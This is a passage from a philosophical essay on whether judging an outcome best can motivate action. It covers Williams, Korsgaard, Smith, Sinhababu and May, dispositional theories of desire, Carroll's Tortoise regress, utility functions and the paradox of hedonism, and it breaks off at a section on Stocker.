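Bernard Williams thought that someone has a reason to do a thing only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what she already cares about. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because he would lose the motive if he corrected his mistake.

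Williams held that an agent can deliberate from loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as ordinary wants, and he counted vividly imagining an outcome as a way of deliberating. Ada may think that she doesn't care about malaria, picture a child shaking with fever, and find that she does. But May (2013) notes in *Because I Believe It’s the Right Thing to Do* that philosophers commonly read Williams as denying that reasoning can produce a new desire if "there is no motivation for the agent to deliberate from". If Ada pictures the child and feels nothing, and nothing else she cares about is at stake, then on this view she has no reason to donate, however good the outcome would be.

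Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) replies that doubt about whether reason can move people has no force unless we already doubt what reason requires. If reason requires only that we take the means to what we want, then reasoning can't give anyone a new end. But if reason also requires Ada to take other people's interests into account, then a rational Ada would respond to that requirement, and her capacity to respond would be among the things from which she deliberates. Korsgaard could therefore accept Williams's condition on reasons and deny that it limits them to what serves a person's existing wants.

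She also pointed out that people sometimes fail to take the means to their own ends because of rage, grief or distraction. We call these people irrational, and we still count means-end reasoning as reasoning. By the same logic, Ada's indifference to the best outcome would not prove that reason has no bearing on it.

Korsgaard's reply removes an obstacle but does not show that reason requires anyone to want the best outcome. Seeing a dentist and giving to strangers may still differ in whether reason requires us to want them. Anyone who thinks Ada's judgement could move her through reason alone needs to say which rational requirement connects that judgement to her motivation.

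In *The Moral Problem*, Smith analysed a desirable outcome as one that people would want if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism, which roughly means that the people were fully informed and had desires that fitted together. On this analysis, if Ada judges that fewer malaria deaths would be desirable, she believes that she would want fewer deaths if she reasoned perfectly. If she doesn't want fewer deaths, her attitudes clash. Reasoning can remove the clash by giving her the desire, even if she has no earlier desire that the new one serves. She could also remove it by giving up the belief, because the only requirement is that her belief and desire match.

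This answers Hutcheson's point about heaps of stones only if Ada judges both that V(give) > V(keep) and that the higher-ranked outcome is worth wanting. Without the second judgement, her attitudes don't clash, so anyone who relies on Smith's coherence requirement must get her to accept that judgement too.

Smith's requirement also can't guarantee that everyone will want the same outcome. His original theory implied that nothing is desirable unless all ideal reasoners would come to want it, and he now concedes that he failed to show that they would. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each consider the other's arguments, reject them and reach a coherent view. We can't say which of them has reasoned badly without first assuming which outcomes are desirable. Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from the nature of agency. But even if the 1994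 project failed, the coherence requirement could explain how Ada comes to want what she has already judged desirable.

### Roberta at the film and the governor of Florida

Much of the recent argument concerns Roberta, a student Darwall invented in *Impartial Reason* (1983). She grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease, earn low wages and face violence when they try to form a union. The film shocks her. In the discussion afterwards, somebody suggests boycotting one of the companies, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall thinks her awareness of the workers' suffering can explain this decision, even if she had no general desire to relieve suffering before she saw the film.

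Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, thinks that Roberta already wanted others not to suffer. He adds to Smith's 1987 argument the claim that reasoning can change what people want only if it starts from something they already want. His evidence is Roberta's shock. On his view, desires not only produce actions but also direct people's attention and make them pleased or upset by news about what they want, and vivid images strengthen desires. A person who wants others not to suffer will therefore be dismayed to learn that there is more suffering than she thought, and seeing it on film will strengthen her desire.

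Sinhababu compares Roberta to himself to explain how she could have had this desire all along but never looked for ways to help anyone. He strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but he rarely thinks about it because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe. If he heard that she was in danger, he would think of little else. Similarly, nothing in Roberta's upbringing had activated her desire.

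He then imagines Pinkerton, a rather sadistic man who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton watches the same film, pictures the workers' situation just as vividly, and looks for a summer job as one of the company's anti-union thugs. This is a good reason to doubt that vivid awareness alone made Roberta want to help. But it doesn't count against the view that Roberta's *judgement* moved her, because Pinkerton presumably doesn't judge that he ought to help the workers. A better test would be a man who makes Roberta's judgement, understands it as well as she does, and still signs up with management. Externalists think such a man is possible, and anti-Humeans can agree but say that he is irrational.

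In May's version of the story, Roberta comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and this belief causes her to help. He argues that we ordinarily accept explanations like this without looking for anything further. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison for allegedly lewd behaviour at a 1969 concert, he said he was doing it simply because he thought it was right. May thinks we should take such remarks literally unless we have good reason not to, and that Humeans must therefore show that Crist also had an earlier desire.

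May searched the internet to show how common these explanations are. He reports over 35 million results for phrases such as "because she thought it was the right thing to do", and 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". These numbers are weak evidence. About half of the 35 million came from "because it was the right thing to do", which mentions neither a belief nor a desire. People also mention only a belief when they have a relevant desire too. When they say they took an umbrella because they thought it would rain, we still assume they wanted to stay dry.

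May has a better point about which explanations make sense. A belief that it will rain makes sense of taking an umbrella only if we assume a wish to stay dry. Crist's belief that the pardon was right seems to show what he saw in it without any such assumption. James Lenman, a Humean, disagrees. He allows that a belief about what is right could cause a desire, but he thinks the desire would make no more sense than a sudden wish to put parsley on the moon, caused by the thought that there isn't any there. May answers that the cases plainly differ, because believing an action is right is a way of seeing something in its favour, while believing the moon has no parsley is not a way of seeing anything in favour of putting some there.

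May also asks where Roberta's supposed earlier desire came from. If every desire that makes sense of an action needs a prior desire, the Humean faces an endless series of desires. But if a desire that arises from habit or a moving experience can make sense of an action, May sees no principled reason why one that arises from a belief couldn't.

Sinhababu answers that the Humean theory is simpler. Both sides agree that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that reasoning did not produce. If similar desires can explain everything else people do, we do not need a second kind of motivation. His best example is a lecturer who has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow. Friends invite him to a party, but he stays in to mark, and says that he is doing what he has to do and not what he wants to do. The lecturer's "have to" may be an aversion to breaking his promise, even though he seems to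 be acting from obligation and against his desires. Sinhababu points out that the thought of the party excites him, while the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious, and that anxiety is typical of aversions. A man surrounded by bees feels anxious too, and nobody thinks that he moves away because of a moral belief.

The lecturer's case shows that acting from duty can *feel* different from acting on a desire and still involve one. It doesn't show that his aversion came before his judgement that he had to mark the papers. May also doubts that simplicity is a reliable guide to the mind, since psychologists who study memory have come to distinguish more and more kinds of memory. In any case, he says, anti-Humeans need only one more way for a belief to lead to a desire, not a new kind of mental state.

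We can't settle this by introspection, because desires can move us without our noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a shop because it has a mirror, without realising that this is his reason. Ada may likewise be sincere but wrong when she reports that she had no interest in strangers before she read the accounts. Sinhababu's case is strongest if what she read upset her, and weakest if she went through the figures calmly, judged that giving was best, and only then began to care. Even if he is right, he claims only to describe human beings, and he thinks another kind of agent could get new desires from its beliefs alone.

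### Would a good person want to do whatever is right?

Smith bases another argument against externalists on how good people's motives change when their judgements do. He asks us to imagine a friend who reads the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, becomes convinced, and starts helping strangers as much as his own family. Later the friend decides that his family has a special claim on him after all, and he goes back to helping them more.

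If moral judgements don't motivate by themselves, the externalist has to explain why the friend's motives change when his judgements do. A standing desire to do *whatever is right* would explain it, because he would want to help strangers for as long as he thought it was right, and then stop. A desire to help strangers won't explain it, because he had no such desire until he changed his mind.

Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire, because the idea of rightness is part of what he wants. A *de re* desire is a desire for the thing itself. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop", which can mean that I want some sloop or other, or that I want a particular sloop.

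Smith thinks good people care about the things that are right, not only about rightness. His example is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. The man believes it is right to save his wife, and wants to save her *only* because he wants to do what is right. Smith calls this a moral fetish. He concludes that the externalist must either leave the friend's changes of motive unexplained or describe a good man as a fetishist. If the judgement itself can produce a desire to help strangers, we can explain the changes and still say the friend cares about the strangers.

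The example of the wife is persuasive, but Lillehammer points out that it doesn't involve a change of mind. When people do change their minds, a desire to do right can look admirable. Someone who has always thought morality undemanding might discover that it requires him to give up everything he owns. We would hardly blame him if, at first, he did it only because it was right. Lillehammer also describes a woman who is tired of her husband and meets a charming man at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, and only her general desire to do right stops her from having an affair. In another case, a father reports his son for murder, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be strange to think less of the father for having no direct desire to send his son to his death.

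These cases show that a desire to do whatever is right can be a useful backup. Smith could accept this but still deny that such a desire should be a good person's *only* moral motive. James Dreier avoids the problem differently in *Dispositions and Fetishes* (2000). He suggests that the good person has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. She wants to be someone who wants to do what is right. When she changes her mind about what is right, this desire leads her to want what she now thinks right, and she can want it for its own sake. Similarly, someone who is tired of being single may want to fall in love, but if she succeeds, she doesn't love her partner merely as a means to being in love.

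Ada might once have thought that the donkey charity did the most good. If she switched to fighting malaria only because she wanted to do whatever was best, she would care about the children only as long as she thought helping them was best. On Dreier's account, she instead wanted to care about whatever was best. This led her to want fewer children to die, and she now wants that for their sake. Externalists can therefore explain why a good person's motives follow her judgements without making her a fetishist.

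But wanting to want something often isn't enough, as with the many people who want to want to exercise and still don't want to. Dreier needs the second-order desire to be effective, so that the good person reliably comes to want what she judges right. If this happens without her planning it, it is hard to distinguish from the rational tendency that Smith would attribute to her.

### What must Ada already have?

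Everyone in this dispute thinks that something about Ada was already in place before she read the accounts. They disagree about what it was.

| View | What Ada needs beforehand | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhababu | A desire, perhaps dormant, that others not suffer | Other people's suffering |
| Williams | Some concern from which she can deliberate towards giving | Anything that leads there |
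| Dreier | An effective desire to want what is right | Her own desires |
| Smith | A tendency to bring her desires into line with her beliefs about what is desirable | No particular outcome |
| Korsgaard | A capacity to respond to whatever reason requires | No particular outcome |
| May | A disposition to go from judging an action right to wanting to do it | No particular outcome |

May accepts that some people go from the judgement to the desire and others don't, and he explains the difference by a "mere disposition". He denies that this disposition is a desire, because it has no goal. When Ada comes to want to give, she isn't achieving something she wanted earlier.

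Humeans also need a disposition that has no goal of its own. Suppose Ada wants fewer children to die and believes that a bank transfer would help. She still has to connect the desire with the belief, and her disposition to take the means to her ends does this. If she lacked that disposition, a further desire to take the means to her ends wouldn't help, because she would then have to take the means to satisfying *that* desire. "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", by Lewis Carroll, describes a similar regress. So anti-Humeans can't be faulted simply for relying on a disposition that isn't itself a desire.

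Anti-Humeans accept a weak form of the old objection, that no outcome can move an agent who has no standing dispositions at all. The same is true of belief, since evidence convinces only those disposed to respond to it. But they still reject Hutcheson and Hume's stronger claim that the agent must already care about the end, or about something it serves. The disposition May describes differs from benevolence, since it would have led Ada to give her £1,000 to the donkeys if she had judged that best. It can also give her a new end, which the means-taking disposition cannot, yet it involves much less than kindness or loyalty.

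A Humean may doubt that this disposition really differs from a standing desire to do whatever is best. Sinhababu's account of what desires do suggests a way to tell them apart. If Ada had the desire, we would expect her to look for better charities and to be pleased to learn that an old gift had done more good than she expected. We would expect neither if she had only the disposition, until she happened to judge what was best. Some people seek out moral arguments, and they probably have the desire. Someone who comes across an argument by chance, and starts to care only after accepting it, fits the anti-Humean description better.

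The critics are right that two people can make the same judgement about malaria and understand it equally well, yet only one of them may come to want to give. May attributes the difference to one person being better constituted than the other, and Sinhababu attributes it to what they already wanted. On either account, a charity that hoped to get money from both would have to find out how people come to have the desire or the disposition.

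## Is wanting an outcome itself a standing disposition?

Suppose Ada now wants fewer children to die of malaria, whether she got this desire from reading the charity's accounts or had it all along. The critics held that an outcome moves only people who have a corresponding disposition. A defender of outcome-defined objectives can reply that wanting the outcome may be that disposition. The critics' claim would then be the truism that nobody pursues an outcome without some tendency to pursue it, and it would no longer be an objection. But if wanting is something else, Ada could want fewer deaths and still lack whatever would get her to act.

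### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory says that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. In this simple form, the theory counts too many things as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter but doesn't want to. Philosophers therefore usually add beliefs to the definition:

*To want p is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring about p.*

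The woman doesn't seek out situations that she believes will make her stutter, so on this definition she doesn't want to.

In Robert Stalnaker's version, a person who wants *p* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if her beliefs were true. This explains how Ada could want fewer deaths and still send her money to a fraudulent charity. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, adds that only her beliefs about how to get *p* need to be true, and that perceptions or memories can take the place of beliefs, so a dog can want its dinner even if it has no beliefs. And because a person can have a disposition without acting on it, Ada can want fewer deaths while she is asleep, or while she is acting on a stronger desire for a bicycle.

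On this theory, every desire includes a disposition to take the means to satisfy it. If Ada wants fewer deaths, she is already disposed to pursue fewer deaths, just as a soluble tablet already has a tendency to dissolve.

Habits seem to be a problem for the theory, because they too are dispositions to act. Pineda-Oliva has a habit of pacing when he answers the phone, but we wouldn't say that he therefore wants to pace. He replies that habits are much more rigid than desires. When the phone rings, he starts walking, always in the same way. His desire to visit Canada in August could lead him to do many different things in many different situations, depending on what he believes would get him there. We could test Ada's annual gift in the same way. If she would keep paying into the same account after learning that the charity had stopped working on malaria, she has a habit of giving, but that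 habit isn't a desire for fewer malaria deaths.

The same flexibility helps with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. Pineda-Oliva thinks this man does want to turn radios on, and that the case seems odd only because he has no further purpose. Pineda-Oliva changes the example so that the man is disposed to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, he switches on a radio, opens the window to let in traffic noise, or starts singing, and few people would deny that he wants noise.

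Dennis Stampe describes a harder case for the theory. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves may then dispose him to serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, and that the player's belief doesn't have this function. This response seems reasonable, but it means that not every disposition that matches the definition is a desire.

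The definition also assumes that we have described correctly what the person wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she isn't disposed to drink it. They argue as follows:

1. If Millie had a desire that *any* drinking of milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk.
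2. She isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk available.
3. So she has no such desire, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk.

Millie wants to get milk in some ways but not others. Ada's desire may be limited in the same way, which matters because an outcome-defined objective leaves out how anyone brings the outcome about. Suppose Ada believed that stealing £1,000 from her employer for the charity would be best overall, counting every effect. If she has no tendency at all to steal it, she doesn't want the best outcome however it comes about. She might instead want it unconditionally but have a stronger aversion to theft, though we would then expect her to feel at least a little tempted.

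### Wanting without being able to act

Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that a creature could have desires without any disposition to act. His example was the Weather Watchers, whom he describes in a passage quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but are by nature unable to do anything. A Weather Watcher can hope all morning for the sun to come out without being disposed to do anything about it.

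Strawson concluded that desire is essentially connected with feeling. On his view, a Weather Watcher who wants sunshine is disposed to be pleased when it seems sunny and displeased when it doesn't. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the Weather Watcher example succeeds against the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but he questions Strawson's own account of wanting in terms of pleasure.

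Strawson holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. This rules out the obvious reply that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act because they would do something about the weather if they could. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, illustrates the restriction with his own tendency to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would applaud too if someone first arranged it into a person like him, but the heap isn't disposed to applaud. Similarly, if we gave a Weather Watcher limbs and the power to move them, we couldn't infer from what it did next how it had been disposed before.

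Milligan thinks ordinary people also have desires without dispositions to act. In his example, Mr X has written a paper arguing that Torter, a substance on a distant planet, is H₂O. His best friend, Mr Y, hopes the paper is right. If Y understands the paper, he must also want Torter to be H₂O, for his friend's sake, though he has no other interest in the matter and can do nothing to make it true. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness" that makes it a real desire rather than an idle fancy.

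A defender of the action-based theory can say that Y *would* act if he believed he could affect what Torter was. Pineda-Oliva similarly says that someone who wants the temperature to drop would try to lower it if she thought she could. Milligan objects that allowing conditions this broad lets us find a disposition to go with any desire. But he also accepts that a change of belief can trigger a disposition, since he doesn't applaud until he believes the opera is over. So the reply works better for Y than for the Weather Watchers, because Y is already an agent and would only need a new belief.

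Grant and Phillips-Brown suggest that the link between desires and dispositions may hold only for certain agents and needn't apply to beings who can't act. Ada can act, so she could have the disposition whenever she has the desire. But if the Weather Watchers really want sunshine, wanting can't consist in being disposed to act. Ada's desire would then be separate from her tendency to act on it, and she might have the desire without the tendency. Strawson's theory still makes wanting a disposition, because a lasting tendency to be pleased or upset is one, but that kind of disposition doesn't guarantee any action.

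### Desire as a way of learning

Timothy Schroeder also separates desire from the tendency to act, but he relies on neuroscience instead of an imaginary species. He argues that a single brain system, the dopamine-releasing reward system, causes the actions, the pleasure and much of the attention that we associate with desire. He thinks its output is a kind of unconscious learning in which rewards make the behaviour that led to them more likely. On his theory, to want *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive this learning. If Ada wants fewer children to die, news that fewer have died works as a reward in her brain. Her desire normally also disposes her to act and to feel pleased, but neither disposition is part of the desire itself.

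Carolyn Morillo read the same kind of evidence differently, identifying dopamine release with pleasure and desires with episodes of pleasure. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder on this point, since some drugs cause pleasure without involving the reward system, and rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. This shows that dopamine isn't pleasure, but not that desire is learning.

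Schroeder's theory allows that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or doing anything to bring them about. Many philosophers doubt that such a creature wants sunny days. Schroeder has to answer that scientists can discover what desire is, even if it turns out to lack the features we usually recognise it by.

An advantage of his theory is that a desire can stay the same while its effects vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well. He is more strongly disposed to help her when he is wide awake and in a good mood than when he is sleepy or low, but we wouldn't say that he wants her to do well any less whenever he gets sleepy. This is easy to explain if the desire causes the disposition. Someone who thinks that the desire *is* the disposition can reply that tiredness interferes with it,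 as damp interferes with a match's tendency to light. This reply is plausible for brief tiredness, but less so the longer the interference lasts.

Schroeder's theory would reopen the question about Ada. Her desire for fewer deaths would normally dispose her to act, but it could fail to. To be motivated, she would need the desire to produce that disposition.

### Does "standing" just mean "dispositional"?

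Philosophers often contrast occurrent desires with standing ones and assume that the standing ones are the dispositions. Some hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that standing desires seem to explain things in their own right. For example, when Nora visits her boyfriend, she notices a new tin of tea on the counter without having to think about tea first, because she already wanted to know what tea there was.

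Gary Bartlett, in *Occurrent States* (2018), rejects the two usual ways of drawing the distinction, which equate occurrent states with conscious ones and non-occurrent states with dispositional ones. He proposes that an occurrent state is an active one. This fits the case of a man whose unconscious desire for a new inkstand makes him move so clumsily that he breaks his old one, since the desire is clearly active.

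If the action-based theory is right, a desire is a disposition whether or not it is active. Ada's desire for fewer deaths is a disposition both when she is asleep and when she is on the bus, typing her bank details into her phone. So "dispositional" describes what kind of state a desire is, "occurrent" means that it is active now, and neither term implies how long it will last. Ada's ten-minute desire on the bus was dispositional and occurrent, but it wasn't standing in the sense of being a *lasting* tendency.

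Pineda-Oliva argues that how long a desire lasts depends on what is desired. We usually stop wanting something once we believe we have it. If he wants to talk to his boss about a pay rise, the desire ends when they have talked, though he may still think it was good to talk. He uses this example against the theory that wanting something consists in its appearing good to us. Other desires, like the desire for a long and healthy life, last because they take so long to satisfy. The greatest possible happiness would take even longer to achieve, so nobody would reach the point of having it and stop wanting it.

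This shows only that success won't end such a desire. On the bus, Ada wanted something that will take decades, and she had forgotten about it by dinner.

Pineda-Oliva also distinguishes wanting chocolate from liking it. A person who wants some chocolate and eats it no longer has that desire, but she still likes chocolate, which will lead her to form new desires for it. He therefore thinks liking is a disposition to form desires rather than a desire itself. Kindness may be similar. Once Ada has made her transfer, she no longer wants to send that £1,000. If she is kind, she will want to help again when the next appeal arrives, and perhaps when her neighbour breaks a leg. So even if wanting an outcome is always a disposition, it needn't be the lasting kind Hume meant by "durable principles".

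### Carroll's Tortoise and the bank transfer

Whichever theory of desire is correct, something has to lead Ada from her goal, and her belief about how to achieve it, to making the bank transfer. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why another belief or desire can't do this. The dialogue, which Nagel also drew on, is about believing a conclusion, but philosophers have adapted it to action.

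Carroll takes his example from Euclid. Premise A is that if two things each equal a third, they equal one another. Premise B is that two sides of a particular triangle each equal the same third thing. The conclusion, Z, is that those sides equal one another. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles gets him to accept C, that Z must be true if A and B are. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that Z must be true if A, B and C are. Some months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

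If A and B are true, Z already follows, so C doesn't make the argument stronger. The Tortoise lacks any tendency to draw the conclusion. *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* (Engel 2004) attributes a similar diagnosis to Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing a rule of inference is knowing *how* to do something, rather than knowing that a further statement is true.

Simon Blackburn, James Dreier and Peter Railton have discussed practical versions of this regress. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's means/ends rule, which is roughly that if you desire something and believe an action will get it, you ought to do that action. Imagine that Ada reasons like the Tortoise. She accepts the goal of fewer malaria deaths, and she accepts that sending £1,000 would help to achieve it, but she doesn't send the money.

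Achilles offers her Dreier's rule. Ada accepts it, agrees that she therefore ought to send the money, and still doesn't send it.

He now decides that she needs a desire rather than another statement, so he somehow gets her to want to do whatever the rule requires. But she would have to take the means to satisfy this new desire too, and that is the step she failed to take before.

If desire is a disposition to act, Ada can't want fewer deaths without having some tendency to prevent deaths. If she has no such tendency, she has only *agreed* with the goal, as she might agree with a sentence in a report. If Strawson or Schroeder is right, she could really want fewer deaths and still lack the tendency. Whether the tendency is part of wanting or separate from it, we can't give it to her by getting her to accept more claims.

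Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes this point with an invented word in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle". It won't do anything unless it has a process that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system that controls its actions. Adding the belief that sending fuzzle actions to that system is itself fuzzle won't help. Yudkowsky calls the missing process a "dynamic", something that happens in a mind rather than data the mind stores.

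One reader objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic telling it to run the first one, and so on forever. The reply was that a dynamic acts rather than giving instructions. This seems right. Each premise Achilles added had an effect only if the Tortoise used it, and he could always fail to. But a process that goes from a goal and a belief to an action runs without anyone having to use it.

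The regress therefore supports the claim that an agent needs a disposition to take the means to her goals. It doesn't show that she needs benevolence or any other character disposition, since an embezzler also has to get from a goal and a belief to an action. Like Hume's argument about usefulness, it applies even if the goal doesn't last.

### Does belief need a disposition too?

A defender of outcome-defined objectives may think that this argument proves too much. Carroll's original story was about belief, and in it even a proof can't make the Tortoise believe its conclusion. Geometry isn't defective just because it doesn't convince people who never draw conclusions, so the defender may see no defect in an objective that doesn't motivate people who never take the means to their ends.

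The best answer is to accept the comparison. According to *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010), no norm of reasoning or conduct can move the mind by itself, but we can accept this without giving up the norms. *Constructivism and particularism* argues that the lesson of Carroll's story "carries straight across" from reasoning about what to believe to reasoning about what to do. So a critic can't use the regress to show that goals are uniquely powerless, since a valid argument is just as powerless to move the Tortoise.

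But the comparison only partly supports the defender. Jollimore points out that purely formal methods of reasoning need material to work on, which people have to get from somewhere else. Just as someone who draws conclusions perfectly still needs some beliefs to draw them from, someone who takes the means to all his ends still needs some ends. Hutcheson's man with no desire for heaps may draw every conclusion correctly and efficiently get whatever he does want, but he will still leave the stones where they are.

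So there were two gaps between Ada's judgement that V(give) > V(keep) and her gift. She had to come to want the better outcome, and she had to be disposed to act on what she wanted. The regress is about the second gap, while Hutcheson and Hume were mainly concerned with the first.

### Ten people or thirty?

The means-taking disposition looks simple when Ada knows that a transfer will help, but it is less so when she has to choose between uncertain means. Suppose a rescue coordinator has one helicopter and two ships are sinking.

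| Option | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

If either attempt fails, nobody survives. The expected number of people saved, which is the average if the same situation came up many times, is 15 for B and 9 for the other option.

The coordinator could accept those numbers and still not choose B. She may agree that saving 30 people is better than saving 10, and that saving 10 is better than saving none. This ranks all three possible outcomes, but she also needs a way to weigh a better outcome against a smaller chance of getting it. At least three rules for doing so are consistent with her ranking. If she picks the option with the highest expected number of people saved, she will choose B. If she picks the one most likely to save somebody, she will choose A. She might also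 give each extra person saved a little less weight than the last, for instance by taking the square root of the number saved. Then A scores 0.9 × √10 ≈ 2.85 and B scores 0.5 × √30 ≈ 2.74, so she will choose A.

We could add to the objective that the coordinator should maximise the expected number saved. That would settle which option is best according to the objective, but it wouldn't make her launch the helicopter. She could work out that the rule selects B, agree with it, and still do nothing, like the Tortoise. She has to *apply* the rule, so that comparing 15 with 9 leads her to give the order. She may do this because of her training, without thinking about the rule at all.

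This makes the means-taking disposition more demanding than it first appeared. Both options are means of saving people, so a tendency to take the means to her ends will lead the coordinator to send the helicopter somewhere. But she won't send it to the larger ship unless she is also disposed to treat risks in a particular way. That disposition still isn't a character trait such as kindness, since a gambler choosing between a 0.9 chance of £10 and a 0.5 chance of £30 also needs some way of treating risks.

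### What a utility function describes

Decision theorists use a utility function to describe an agent who does choose, so it may seem that one could provide what is missing. They can work out its values from her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a basic result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that enough facts about which things a minimally rational person prefers to others determine *how much* she prefers them.

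Let the coordinator's utility be 0 for saving nobody, *u* for saving 10 people and 1 for saving 30. The expected utility of A is then 0.9 × *u*, and the expected utility of B is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If her preferences fit the theory, *u* must be more than 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, if she prefers A, and less than that if she prefers B. If each life counted equally for her, *u* would be one third, so A would have an expected utility of 0.3 and she would choose B.

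On one interpretation, the utility function is just a summary of how she is disposed to choose. "B has more utility for her" means that she would choose B, given the chance. Her utility function then couldn't move her without a disposition, because she wouldn't have the function unless she had the dispositions. But this would also mean that B's higher utility can't explain why she chose it, just as a man's average arrival time of ten past nine can't explain why he is often late.

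On the other interpretation, the function describes mental states that cause her choices, such as how strongly she wants each outcome, so it can help explain what she does. Imagine two coordinators who would make the same choice in every rescue. One wants the sailors to live, and the other wants the praise she gets for each sailor saved. The same summary fits their choices about rescues, but different desires cause those choices. Someone who thinks the function only summarizes choices can reply that the two would choose differently if the praise stopped, so a fuller list of choices would tell them apart. But the natural explanation for that difference is that they wanted different things all along.

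The mental-state interpretation therefore seems better for explaining what moves someone, though an economist may need only the summary to predict her choices. But interpreting the numbers as mental states brings back the gap in the regress. If they measure how strongly the coordinator wants each outcome, and wanting is what Strawson or Schroeder thinks it is, she could have every number in the function without being disposed to send the helicopter anywhere, which would be impossible if wanting were a disposition to act. Even if wanting is such a disposition, a preference isn't always a desire. As Pineda-Oliva notes, someone who has to choose between two things she dislikes may prefer one of them and want neither.

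We can also write down a utility function that doesn't describe anyone. The rescue service might print one in its manual, with the utility of a rescue proportional to the number of people saved. A new coordinator could memorize it and correctly calculate that B is better. It would become *her* utility function only when she was disposed to choose according to it or, on the other interpretation, when she wanted each outcome as much as the function specifies.

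## Does acting only for the best outcome defeat itself?

Suppose Ada wants the best outcome, is disposed to act on that desire, and wants nothing else for its own sake. She eats, works and sees her friends only because doing so makes the world better. Hume's objection doesn't apply to her, because she cares about the end. But several philosophers have argued that someone like her would still fail to bring about the best outcome, because some of the best things in life come only to people who care about something other than the best outcome. They grant that the outcome motivates Ada, but argue that things would go better if something else motivated her.

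### The paradox of hedonism

The best-known argument of this kind is about hedonists, people whose only ultimate end is to be as happy as possible. Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), imagines a hedonist who notices that some people who think less about their own happiness are happier than he is. John Stuart Mill reached a similar view after a mental crisis in his youth. Friendship, love and absorbing work make people happy, but they seem to require caring about the friend or the work, and the hedonist cares only about what he gets from them.

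A person can, without contradiction, want something and fail to get it because of how they pursue it. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, can keep an insomniac awake. Railton calls the paradox "pragmatic, not logical" and thinks a sensible hedonist can mostly avoid it.

His example is a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. He works at this for a long time, finds that he enjoys it, and plays better. He would have given up the new approach if his game had worsened, but he now also plays for the sake of playing. He doesn't have to hide his ambition from himself, because he can want to win and still be absorbed in a rally.

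A hedonist could approach friendship in the same way. If he notices that happy people are often loyal, he has to find out how to become loyal, because their happiness doesn't come from merely seeming loyal. If he succeeds, he will act for his friends' sake, though he would reconsider if loyalty made him miserable.

Railton's example of Ned shows that someone can maximise one thing and still care about others. Ned has expensive tastes, a second marriage and children reaching college age, so he tries to make as much money as he can, but he still does what he does for his children's sake as well as for the money. Railton uses him to answer the worry that maximum happiness, unlike a limited goal such as winning at tennis, leaves no room for any other goal. But Ned wants the money largely *because* he cares about his children, while the hedonist has to start caring about his friends because he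 wants to be happy, so the tennis player is a better model for the hedonist.

Railton also concedes that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of something else. A hedonist who discovered this would have a reason to stop being a hedonist.

The paradox doesn't automatically apply to Ada, because her goal is the best outcome for everyone. A hedonist without friends loses much of his own happiness, which is all he wanted. Ada would lose some happiness too, but hers is a tiny part of the total, and the evenings she saves may be worth more to other people. To show that she defeats her own purpose, a critic would have to show that living this way makes her worse at helping others or harms the people around her by more than everyone else gains.

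### Stocker's hospital visitor

Michael Stocker argued in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976) that a person like Ada would miss out on more than happiness. By "schizophrenia" he meant a split between what people value and what moves them, not the illness.

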